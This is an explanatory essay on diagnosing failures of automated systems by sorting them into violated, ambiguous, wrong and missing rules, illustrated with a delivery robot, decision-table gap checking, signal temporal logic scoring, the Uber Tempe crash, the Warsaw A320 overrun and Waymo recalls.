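**Violated.** A woman walking at 1.2 metres per second is 1.8 metres from the robot's centre and 1.5 metres from its bumper. The robot should be stopping, but its sensor reads 2.3 metres, so it keeps moving. She needs a gap of 1.575 metres, so it is already too late. With an accurate sensor, the robot would have braked in time, whether its programmer measured from the bumper or the centre. "Within 2 m" is also ambiguous in this case, but both interpretations required a stop, so the ambiguity did not cause the failure.

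This failure is **ambiguous** because the rule's 2 metres could be measured from the robot's centre or from its bumper. A man walking at 1.4 metres per second is 2.2 metres from the centre and 1.9 from the bumper, so he is within 2 metres only if the distance is measured from the bumper. The programmer used the centre because the software tracks that point, so the robot begins to stop only when the gap in front of its bumper is 1.7 metres. It needs a gap of 1.775 metres to avoid the man, so it touches him just before it comes to rest. Had the programmer measured from the bumper, the robot would have stopped with more than 20 centimetres to spare.

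A designation fixes this problem. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, drawing on Zave and Jackson, defines a designation as an informal description of what a term refers to in the world. For the robot, it might be "distance means the shortest horizontal gap between any part of the robot's shell and any part of the person's body".

**Wrong or missing.** A runner 3 metres from the robot's bumper approaches at 2.5 metres per second, and the gap between them closes at 3 metres per second. The robot needs a gap of at least 2.875 metres to stop before reaching her, so it would just manage if it began to stop now. But its stopping rule does not apply until she is within 2 metres, which is too late. If the specification reads "stop when a person is within 2 m, otherwise proceed", the robot obeyed a clear rule, but the rule was wrong because its assumption about walking speed was false. If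 no clause covers people further than 2 metres away, a rule for runners was missing.

The questions apply to the last moment at which a different action would have kept the requirement true. In the runner example, that moment is when she is 2.875 metres from the robot. An analyst who looks instead at the moment when she is 1.9 metres away finds a clear rule and a robot obeying it, and learns little.

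Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to fix a failed argument: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. In the runner example, engineers could make the robot brake at 3 metres, keep it off paths where people run, or accept a gentle bump. Strengthening the domain knowledge helps only if the new assumption is true, and writing in a design document that nobody runs near the robot does not make it true.

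### Where the machine ends

The woman's case is a violation only if the sensor counts as part of the machine. If the specification had been "stop when the sensor reports a person within 2 m", the software would have complied, because the sensor reported 2.3 m. The false item would then be the assumption that reported distances are true, and the verdict would change from violated to wrong, although the robot and the collision would be the same. The earlier red-light specification, which began "when the cameras report red", also treated the cameras as outside the machine, so a camera error did not violate it.

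Van Lamsweerde accepts both boundaries. He treats sensors and actuators as part of the machine early in a project and later limits the machine to the software. For diagnosis, the analyst needs to choose one boundary before asking the four questions and keep it throughout. The whole robot or vehicle is usually the better choice, because if the boundary includes only the software, nearly every perception error counts as a false assumption about the world, and only programming bugs and computer faults count as "violated".

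A failure can also be classified differently at different levels of the design. If the supplier promised a sensor accurate to within half a metre, the sensor met its specification, but the robot still violated the 2-metre rule. At the sensor's level, the accuracy figure was a wrong rule. Engineers need both findings because they can keep the 2-metre rule but have to change the purchasing document.

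Someone can come to harm even when the requirement R holds. The robot might stop for a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement and leave her no way past except into the road. If she then comes to harm, R has still held, because the robot never touched her. Van Lamsweerde describes how engineers chain these arguments, showing that specifications secure requirements and that those requirements secure broader ones. The analyst can ask the same four questions one level up, with the requirement in place of the specification. Here, they would find that nobody required the robot to leave room to pass.

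Learned components make the questions harder to answer. Godfrey and colleagues point out that engineers can hope to write S exactly for a conventional program, but that S also becomes informal for systems with learned components. S may also specify a rate. Suppose the specification is to detect 99.9% of people who come within 2 metres. It permits ten misses in 10,000 encounters, so a single miss is not evidence of a violation, but 30 would be. If one of the permitted misses leads to a collision, the system met its specification but the requirement still failed, so the specified rate was the wrong rule. Van Lamsweerde notes that arguments about requirements of this kind are much more complicated, and that engineers have few methods to help with them.

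### How other schemes divide the same failures

Software engineers were sorting defects long before driverless cars. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan described formal inspections in which people with defined roles check a design or program for errors. He considered the way inspectors categorise their findings an important factor in the improvement that inspections produced. Inspectors who follow his method mark each defect as missing, wrong or extra. Orthogonal Defect Classification, which IBM researchers developed in the early 1990s, uses nearly the same labels (missing, incorrect and extraneous) and combines them with a separate label for the type of defect, such as a faulty check or a timing error.

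These labels describe a flaw in a document or program, while the verdicts describe how a rule applied to an event, so the two uses of "missing" are easy to confuse. If the programmer forgot to write the code that stops the robot, an inspector marks the code as missing, but the verdict is "violated" because the specification clearly prescribed a stop. Neither scheme has a label for ambiguity, so an inspector who assumes the bumper interpretation would mark the centre-based code as wrong. "Extra" has no counterpart among the verdicts. Unneeded code can make a robot depart from its specification, and an unneeded rule can cause harm by conflicting with another.

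The road-vehicle standards sort failures differently. According to ISO, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the vehicle depart from it, whereas ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults. To apply both to the woman's collision, an analyst would need to know why the sensor read 2.3 metres. A cracked lens would be a fault under ISO 26262. If the sensor was in working order but could not measure dark clothing accurately, that would be a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448.

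| What happened | Verdict | Inspection label | Road-vehicle standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer left out the code for stopping. | Violated | Missing | Fault |
| A healthy sensor misjudged dark clothing. | Violated | None, if the code is sound | Performance insufficiency |
| The programmer measured from the centre. | Ambiguous | Wrong or incorrect | Insufficiency of specification |
| "Otherwise proceed" let the runner get too close. | Wrong | Wrong or incorrect | Insufficiency of specification |
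| No clause covered people beyond 2 metres. | Missing | Missing | Insufficiency of specification |

The standards split violations in two and group missing, ambiguous and wrong rules together. ISO concedes that the shortcomings ISO 21448 covers could be interpreted as systematic faults, which fall under ISO 26262, but it keeps the two apart because they call for different measures. The same reasoning supports separating missing, ambiguous and wrong rules from one another.

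*GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests safeguards for driving models that take in camera images and text and respond with an action. For one of these models, DriveLM, it sorts each failure on a set of accident scenes into exactly one of four categories. "Rule violation" means that the car broke a traffic rule, and it takes priority whenever it applies. "Reactive participants" covers road users who suddenly appeared or changed course, and "ego decision error" covers the car's own unsafe choices where neither of the first two categories applies. "Others" covers everything else, including ambiguous instructions, errors in recognising the scene and mismatches in interpreting the model's answer.

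Without a safeguard, the model failed 6,413 times. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,395 of these failures as rule violations and 2,400, or 37%, as "others", the largest category. The totals don't separate out the failures that involved ambiguity. Some of those are mixed with unrelated faults under "others", and some could be counted as violations. Because "rule" here means traffic law, a car that ran a red light would count as a violation whether it was misled by an ambiguous instruction or correctly followed a bad specification.

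The scheme suits the paper's purpose of comparing safeguards. SafeAuto, an earlier safeguard that checks decisions against fixed traffic rules, cut violations from 1,395 to 617 but left 2,456 failures under "others". GuardAD, the paper's own system, cut violations to 369 and "others" to 1,685, which was 47% of all remaining failures. An engineer who wanted to reduce the failures under "others" would first have to sort them again.

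### Whether "missing" and "wrong" are one defect

One can object that the runner's case has two verdicts only because of how the specification is worded. If no clause applies at 3 metres, a moving robot carries on, just as it would under "otherwise proceed". The collision is the same, and engineers would probably fix both specifications by making the stopping distance grow with the person's speed. Adding those two words to the specification turns a missing rule into a wrong one. ISO's term "insufficiency of specification" covers both, which seems to support the objection.

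The two verdicts lead engineers to look for different things afterwards, even though the objection is correct about the robot's behaviour in that one collision. Whoever wrote "otherwise proceed" relied on an assumption about how fast people move. Van Lamsweerde observes that engineers who record which specifications depend on which assumptions know what to change when an assumption fails. In the robot's case, they would check every other clause that relies on the 1.6 metres per second limit, such as the one that sets the distance at which it sounds a warning. If nobody considered people beyond 2 metres, there is no assumption to trace, so the team has to ask who else it left out, perhaps cyclists or children chasing a ball.

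An unwritten default is also less stable. A programmer who tidies up the code or retrains a network can change what the robot does at 3 metres without violating the specification, so no test derived from it would catch the change. If the default is written down, the same change is a violation that a test can detect.

A workable convention is to count a rule as present only if a written clause, which may be an explicit "otherwise", covers the situation, and to ignore whatever the code happens to do when no clause applies. Catch-all instructions such as "always proceed safely" do not fit Jackson's forms because they name no definite action that the machine must cause or prevent. They are requirements from which the engineers have yet to derive a specification. If they counted as rules, they would cover every situation and no rule could ever be missing.

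The distinction cannot be drawn when a neural network has no written specification for its behaviour. There is no text to check for an "otherwise", so "missing or wrong" is as precise a verdict as the evidence allows. Jackson warns that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so engineers cannot hope to eliminate missing rules by writing more clauses.

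### Whether analysts agree

The verdicts are useful only if different analysts reach the same ones, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The W, S, R relation comes from conceptual work, not from trials with investigators. Zhang and colleagues report counts for their four categories but no figure for agreement between analysts. Experience with ordinary software suggests that engineers can quickly learn a simple distinction and apply it to a system they know, but that recognising a missing requirement takes close knowledge of the system's purpose, which an outside investigator may lack.

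Anyone who measures agreement has to allow for luck. Suppose two engineers each sort the same 100 failures, and each labels 80 as violated, 10 as missing and 10 as ambiguous. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 66. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

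If the two engineers agree on 80 of 100 failures, κ is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. Their agreement is therefore only about two-fifths of the way from the 66% expected by chance to 100%. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the others, as "violated" will be in any organisation that checks for violations first.

If two competent engineers read the same clause and one concludes that the robot should have stopped while the other concludes that it could proceed, the rule is probably ambiguous. Averaging their answers would hide that ambiguity. The engineers must not know how the event ended, or both will lean towards the reading that would have prevented the harm. The investigator can give them the clause and the situation, leave out the collision, and ask what the robot should do.

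Five readers may be too few to reveal that a rule is ambiguous. If a quarter of engineers would measure a distance from the vehicle's centre and the rest from its bumper, five engineers chosen at random will all choose the bumper about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), and the investigator will wrongly conclude that the rule was clear. With ten engineers, the chance falls to about 6%. The investigator still has to judge whether a minority reading is reasonable, but the programmer's own reading is a good candidate because the programmer implemented it before anyone knew what would happen.

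## Missing rules and missing exceptions

To establish that a rule was missing, an investigator has to check everywhere that someone should have written it down. This differs from investigating an ambiguous clause, where the investigator has a text to show ten engineers and can ask how they read it.

### Looking for something that isn't there

The investigator starts with the clauses of the specification and has to compare their conditions with the situation. A word search could miss a relevant clause, since a woman pushing a bicycle may appear in the document as a "vulnerable road user".

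The investigator next checks the hazard analysis, a list of dangerous situations that engineers draw up before release, with a measure against each. If the situation is on the list but its measure isn't in the specification, somebody failed to carry it over. Sometimes the engineers considered the situation and dismissed it, perhaps because they believed that nobody walks on that road, and the investigator can check that assumption. If the situation isn't on the list at all, the team should also re-examine how it made the list, because it has probably overlooked other hazards.

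Finally, the investigator looks at the tests. A test that recreates the situation and defines the right response shows that someone had a rule in mind, even if nobody wrote it into the specification. But the usual measure of test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, can't reveal a missing rule, because tests can run every line of a program that has no code for people crossing between junctions. The investigator instead has to count the tests for each relevant situation, such as a pedestrian in the road at night, away from a crosswalk.

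### Checking a rule table for gaps

Engineers can find some gaps before an accident if they write their rules as tables. The computer scientist David Parnas helped write the requirements for the US Navy's A-7 aircraft this way in the 1970s. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes a technique for automatically detecting errors in such tables, including missing cases.

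Each row of a rule table has a condition, c, and an action. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", a sound table of n rows satisfies two formulas:

c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true.

cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is never true when rows i and j have different actions.

The first means that every case has a row, and the second means that no case has two conflicting actions. Here is an invented table for a driverless car that reaches standing water.

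| Row | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The water is less than 10 cm deep. | Drive on slowly. |
| 2 | The water is at least 10 cm deep and the speed limit is 30 mph or lower. | Stop. |
| 3 | The water is more than 20 cm deep. | Stop. |

The checker finds a gap by working out when all three conditions are false at once. Row 1's condition is false when the water is at least 10 cm deep. At that depth, row 2's is false only if the speed limit is above 30 mph. Row 3's is false if the water is no deeper than 20 cm. The table therefore has no rule for 15 cm of water on a 40 mph road.

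Rows 2 and 3 overlap, for instance at 25 cm on a 25 mph road, but the overlap is harmless because both require a stop. If someone raised the figure in row 1 to 12 cm, the car would have to both drive on and stop in 11 cm of water on a slow road.

People miss such errors even when they are looking for them. Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues report in *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (2005) that an automated check of the A-7 requirements in 1996 found errors after two independent teams had inspected them by hand. Manual inspection is also expensive. Inspecting the tables for the shutdown system at Darlington, a Canadian nuclear power station, cost millions of dollars.

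Gaps can also arise from timing. Heitmeyer's *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements* distinguishes a condition, which is true or false at a given moment, from an event, which occurs when a condition changes. The event "c becomes true while d holds" requires c to be false and d to be true before the change, and c to be true after it. Suppose a rule requires the car to stop when water comes into view while the car is moving. If the car is parked facing a flood and then sets off, the water is already in view, so the event never occurs and the rule never applies.

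The check covers every combination of the variables in the table, but it cannot detect that a variable is missing. Fast-flowing water 8 cm deep may be more dangerous than still water of the same depth, but under row 1 the car drives through both. Even if someone adds the current to the variables the car measures, the checker still finds no gap, because row 1 already applies to moving water. The verdict is a wrong rule, because the table has a row for this case but the row lacks an exception. An "otherwise" row also prevents the checker from finding gaps, because it makes the first formula true whatever the other rows contain.

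### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

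| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere | Continued |
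| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

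The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the system had already detected it) and from a goal typical of the object's class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

The design gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. In the NTSB's words, it "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This was a missing rule, although Uber knew about the hazard. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, whom they met regularly during testing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In a one-day count in June 2018, the city found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch, though a musical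 event nearby had probably raised the numbers.

A rule for jaywalkers might not have been enough on its own. The system could already predict a mid-block crossing from the movement of anyone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk but doesn't explain how the location affected the classification.

The other design elements were clear rules that the software followed. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its tracking history. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, so the system kept treating her as a new object and lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. But from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it continuously classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. This suggests that the lane goal influenced the prediction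 more than the short history did, so even the full history might not have corrected it.

The car had its last chance to stop during that second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 44 mph, it needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. It could have started slightly later and still slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear, since police calculated that she needed only another 2.1 feet. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits.

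The system then followed two more rules. The first, which Uber called action suppression, held back braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The other rule applied if, after that delay, braking within the system's limits still could not prevent the collision. It called for an alert and a gradual slowdown, without maximum braking to soften the impact. Both rules depended on an attentive operator, but she was looking down towards her phone from about six seconds to about one second before impact. The system did not alert her when the suppression began.

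Removing only the suppression would have helped modestly. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 mph. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving, might have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Uber's braking limits were therefore probably wrong rules too, although Volvo assumed perfect sensors in its simulations.

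In its own test, Uber also ran its September 2018 software on sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By then, Uber had changed the tracking history, the emergency rules and other parts of the software, so we cannot tell from the result which change mattered.

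The NTSB focused much less on the design in its official finding. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes the NTSB as naming the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of the contributing factors. The operator did violate a clear rule, since Uber required her to watch the road. But a more attentive operator alone would not have changed how Uber's software treated the next jaywalker.

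### The Warsaw landing

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, killing one of the pilots and a passenger. Its computer had followed its rules for deciding whether the aircraft was on the ground. The rules exist because an aircraft can crash if its engines reverse thrust in flight or its ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift) rise too early.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions. For the spoilers, they amount to

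(both main landing gears compressed) ∨ (wheels on both main gears turning faster than 72 knots).

The reversers could deploy only when both gears were compressed. Each gear counted as compressed under a load of at least 6,300 kg, so together they had to carry about a fifth of the aircraft's weight.

Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the crew thought both gears were on the ground. They tried to brake and selected reverse thrust, but the wings were still carrying much of the weight. The computer did not register the left gear as compressed until nine seconds after first contact, 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers and reversers then began to work. The wheel brakes, which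 had a separate condition based on wheel speed, started about four seconds later. The runway was covered in water, and the aircraft left it at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

The "or" in the spoiler rule offered less protection than it appears to, because both alternatives needed the left wheels to press on the runway. Without enough weight on that side, the gear would not compress, and wheels that are in the air or sliding on water may not spin up. The rule covered every case, since the spoilers stayed locked whenever neither alternative was true, and the computer followed it. But the rule lacked an exception for an aircraft that had landed on one side and needed to stop, and the crew could not override the lock.

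The delay mattered, though perhaps only barely. The aircraft later slowed at an average of about 2.1 m/s². Had it slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped about 2,600 metres along the runway, assuming the brakes could have worked as well with so little weight on the wheels.

The commission also found a defect in the instructions for pilots. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add up to 20 knots for windshear if the landing distance permitted. It warned that excessive speed at touchdown could lengthen the landing roll by about 25%, but it gave no method for calculating the distance needed at the higher speed, though it gave corrections for less important factors such as icing. Because this rule was missing, pilots couldn't properly evaluate whether they had enough distance to add the speed.

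As in Tempe, the official finding was human error, with the commission blaming the crew's decisions but saying that the braking design and the manual had also affected their actions. It had good reason to blame them, because the tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit and they could still have abandoned the landing. But it also recommended adding the missing corrections to the manual and asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

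### What the flooded-road recall supports

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

The most useful fact for a diagnosis is that the car detected the water, which rules out a simple perception failure. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, omits the detection and describes only a car that may slow down and then drive into standing water, so anyone working from the letter alone might suspect the sensors.

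A missing response is a plausible cause. The specification may have had no instruction to stop for such water on faster roads, like the gap in the invented table. The defect description fits this explanation because it limits the problem to "higher speed roadways", but this is an inference, since Waymo left the cause field blank. Its engineers may have deliberately told the car to slow down without stopping, since a stationary car on a fast road can be hit from behind. In that case the rule was wrong. Or the specification may have required a stop that the planning software failed to carry out, which would be a violation. An investigator would need the clause that applied at 40 mph and the planner's log to decide between these explanations.

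The interim remedy, a narrower operational design domain, doesn't show which of these diagnoses is correct, because keeping cars away from roads that are likely to flood reduces the risk under all of them. NHTSA required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended filing.

### Whether a fallback can cover what nobody listed

All this invites the objection that no list of rules can be complete. Jackson's warning about unlimited exceptions supports it, and so does the table check, which can only test the conditions that someone has listed. The usual reply is that engineers don't need to foresee every case if they add one last row:

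cₙ₊₁ = not (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ).

A default row in a decision table applies whenever no other row does, so the table covers every case. Its action is a fallback, such as slowing to a safe stop.

A fallback for unlisted cases works only if the system recognises that it is in one. Arizona's 2018 order on driverless cars, which the NTSB quotes, describes the minimal risk condition as a response to a failure of the driving system. Uber's system reported no failure in Tempe, so a fallback with that trigger would not have started.

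The fallback action also has to suit the situation. Uber's system had a rule for unknown objects, which was to assume that they would stay still. In Warsaw, the default of keeping the spoilers locked was safe in the air but dangerous on the runway. Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which was its fallback. Stopping is often the safest choice for a car, but not on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire engine.

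Even a well-chosen fallback covers only missing rules. It does nothing when another rule applies but gives the wrong answer, as when Uber's software assumed that a bicycle would continue along its lane. Engineers can reduce this problem by also triggering the fallback when the system's conclusions keep changing. In Tempe, the software reclassified Herzberg several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Braking for any nearby object whose classification kept changing would have started early enough for the car to stop.

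Such a rule would also make cars brake for harmless things. In a fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives two million miles a week, one false alarm every 10,000 miles would mean 200 unnecessary stops a week, some with traffic close behind. Uber later told the NTSB that removing action suppression, along with its other changes, had not increased false alarms, but its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph at the time.

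## Violated rules

To show that a car violated a rule, an investigator needs a clear clause and a recording of the car's behavior to measure against it. "The car was speeding" is too vague for an engineer who has to find the fault and later check the repair. Measuring how far the car was from complying lets the engineer compare runs.

### Scoring a recording

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004, and researchers later added a robustness score, which is positive if the recording keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. For "speed never exceeds 25 mph", the score is

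ρ = minimum over time of 25 − v(t).

If the speed limit is 25 mph and a car's recorded speeds are 24, 27 and 26 mph, subtracting each speed from the limit gives 1, −2 and −1. The smallest difference is −2, so the car broke the rule by 2 mph.

Analysts build longer rules from short ones, and each way of joining them has its own scoring step.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| x is at most c | c − x |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
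| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| if A, then B | the larger of "not A" and B |
| always A | the lowest score of A at any time |
| eventually A | the highest score of A at any time |

Both of Jackson's clause forms fit this notation. "Whenever *c* is true, cause *e* within time *t*" becomes "always, if *c*, then eventually *e*", where "eventually" means within the next *t* seconds. An analyst can therefore score a specification written in his forms with almost no rewriting.

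The score depends only on the worst moment. A car that briefly reaches 27 mph gets the same score, −2, as one that drives at 27 mph for ten minutes, so an analyst interested in duration has to measure it separately.

### When a small change reverses the verdict

Take the rule "whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres, speed must not exceed 15 mph". With *d* for the distance to the pedestrian, the score at each moment is the larger of *d* − 10 and 15 − *v*. For a car travelling at 20 mph:

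- at 10.2 metres, the larger of 0.2 and −5 is 0.2, so the car keeps the rule
- at 9.8 metres, the larger of −0.2 and −5 is −0.2, so it breaks the rule
- at 4 metres, the larger of −6 and −5 is −5, so it breaks the rule by more.

The first two cases have the same speed but opposite verdicts, because their distances differ by 40 centimetres. The lidar may not measure distance that precisely. The score also compares metres with miles per hour, so its size is hard to interpret.

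Dividing each quantity by its measurement error solves both problems. Suppose distances are accurate to 0.3 metres and speeds to 0.5 mph. At 9.8 metres the two parts become −0.67 and −10, and the score is −0.67. Any score between −1 and 1 is within the measurement error, so here the investigator can't tell whether the rule applied yet. At 4 metres the score is −10, so the rule was clearly violated.

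As with the runner and the delivery robot, the decision that matters comes before the car breaks the rule. A car braking at 3 m/s² needs nearly 6 metres to slow from 20 to 15 mph. If the pedestrian is standing still, the car has to start braking about 16 metres from them.

### Replacing one output at a time

An analyst can score the same event twice, once with the distances the car computed and once with the true ones. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 mph and estimates that the pedestrian is 12 metres away when she is 8 metres away. The score is 2 with the car's estimate, because the rule doesn't apply yet, and −2 with the true distance. The car broke the rule, but the distance its planner was using didn't require it to slow down.

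To trace the breach further, engineers replace one component's output at a time with the true value, rerun the rest of the software and score the result again. Here is an invented example for a car that must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians.

| Output replaced | Closest approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 m | −1.5 |
| Object positions, from perception | 2.8 m | +0.8 |
| Future paths, from prediction | 2.6 m | +0.6 |
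| Trajectory, from planning | 3.0 m | +1.0 |
| Steering and braking, from control | 0.6 m | −1.4 |

Three of the replacements remove the breach, but a single fault could produce this result because the modules run in sequence. True paths also correct any prediction error caused by wrong positions, and a good trajectory overrides every error before it. The engineer therefore looks for the earliest replacement that removes the breach. Here that is the object positions, so perception is the likely source. If true positions had left the score at −1.3 and true paths had raised it to +0.6, the likely source would have been prediction.

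Planning needs a different test because there is no single correct trajectory to substitute for the planner's output. If an engineer substitutes a trajectory chosen because it keeps the rule, the violation will nearly always disappear, whatever caused it. A better test is to give the planner the true positions and paths. If the car still breaks the rule and the controller followed the trajectory accurately, the fault is probably in the planner.

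In a simulator, the true values are known exactly. For a real drive, people label the recording frame by frame, or slower software works out the values using later frames, which the car did not have at the time. Both methods make errors, and a half-metre error in a label can matter as much as one in the car's perception.

### When errors cancel out

Replacement can lead engineers to blame the wrong component if one part of the system has been making up for another's error. Suppose a car has to stop no more than a metre short of a line so that a sensor under the road detects it. Its camera software reports the line 0.8 metres further away than it is. Engineers noticed that test cars stopped too late and set the planner to aim 1.3 metres short of the reported line. The car then stopped 0.5 metres short of the real line, and nobody noticed the camera error.

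Years later the brakes wear, and the car rolls 0.7 metres further and stops 0.2 metres over the line. Replacing the reported line position with the true one removes the breach, as the car then stops 0.6 metres short. Under the rule of the earliest successful replacement, perception is therefore to blame, although the brakes are what changed. Restoring the brakes alone also removes the breach. But if engineers repair both, the car stops 1.3 metres short, where the sensor doesn't detect it, and the car breaks the rule by stopping too far back.

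Single replacements also fail when either of two faults alone would have caused the breach, as with the missed pedestrian and the blocked brake command. Engineers therefore have to rescore the event with all known errors corrected before they release a repair. Some research tools automate part of this search.

### A condition the car did not perceive

The Cruise dragging is a violation of this kind if the whole car counts as the machine. Exponent found that the car would have stayed still if it had identified the impact location correctly, so replacing the wrong location with the correct one removes the breach.

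Recall filings seldom allow such a firm conclusion. Waymo's gate and chain recall of May 2025 covered the software in 1,212 vehicles. Waymo left open whether detection or response was at fault. A chain across a driveway is thin and may return few lidar points, so a perception fault is plausible. A car could also detect a closed gate and predict that it would open. The filing doesn't give the number of collisions each fault caused.

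NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told it of nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo said its own safety process had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA opened its inquiry. It installed new software across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, which it said "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout. It isn't clear from the filing whether that car already had the update, which would help show whether the repair worked.

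Waymo's filing on construction zones leaves the same question open, and its description of the defect did not change between NHTSA's versions of 17 June and 2 July 2026. Waymo then had eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California barred its cars from freeways that month, and Waymo filed another recall. The public record can't establish whether the earlier repair dealt with one origin and missed the other, but an investigator should check this early.

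### A condition perceived, and the wrong action

The flooded-road and school bus filings at NHTSA both describe cars that responded to the hazard before driving on, so these defects probably count as violated rules. The response doesn't prove a violation, though, because the cars' specification may have allowed them to drive on.

The recall Waymo filed in November 2026 over police hand signals is harder to classify. It followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, which summarises the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

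A crash report that Waymo sent NHTSA in May probably describes the same event, although the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) has the day and street names blacked out. According to the report, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic and, "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". A passenger car entered at an officer's direction. The Waymo slowed to yield, and the two cars collided at the front corners. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury.

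The report doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, or that the Waymo lost sight of him. Someone reading only the report could conclude that the Waymo waited its turn, moved off and then yielded, which sounds like an ordinary misunderstanding between two drivers. To establish the violation, an investigator needs synchronized times for the officer's signals and the car's movements.

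The replacement data here should include only what a perfectly working sensor could have recorded from where the car stood, which is an officer telling the car to stop and then no view of him. Supplying his true position and signal throughout would probably have kept the car in place, but this would wrongly suggest a perception fault, since no camera can see through traffic. If the car still moves off with the fair replacement data, the fault lies in how the software handles an instruction after the person who gave it disappears from view. The software would then need to keep the instruction in force until an officer releases the car, and better cameras would not help.

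It is still unclear whether the car violated a rule or the rule was missing. If the specification required the car to obey an officer until released, the car violated it. If it covered only officers the car could currently see, no rule applied while the officer was out of view. Either way, the car failed to meet the requirement, because a human driver would be expected to remember the instruction.

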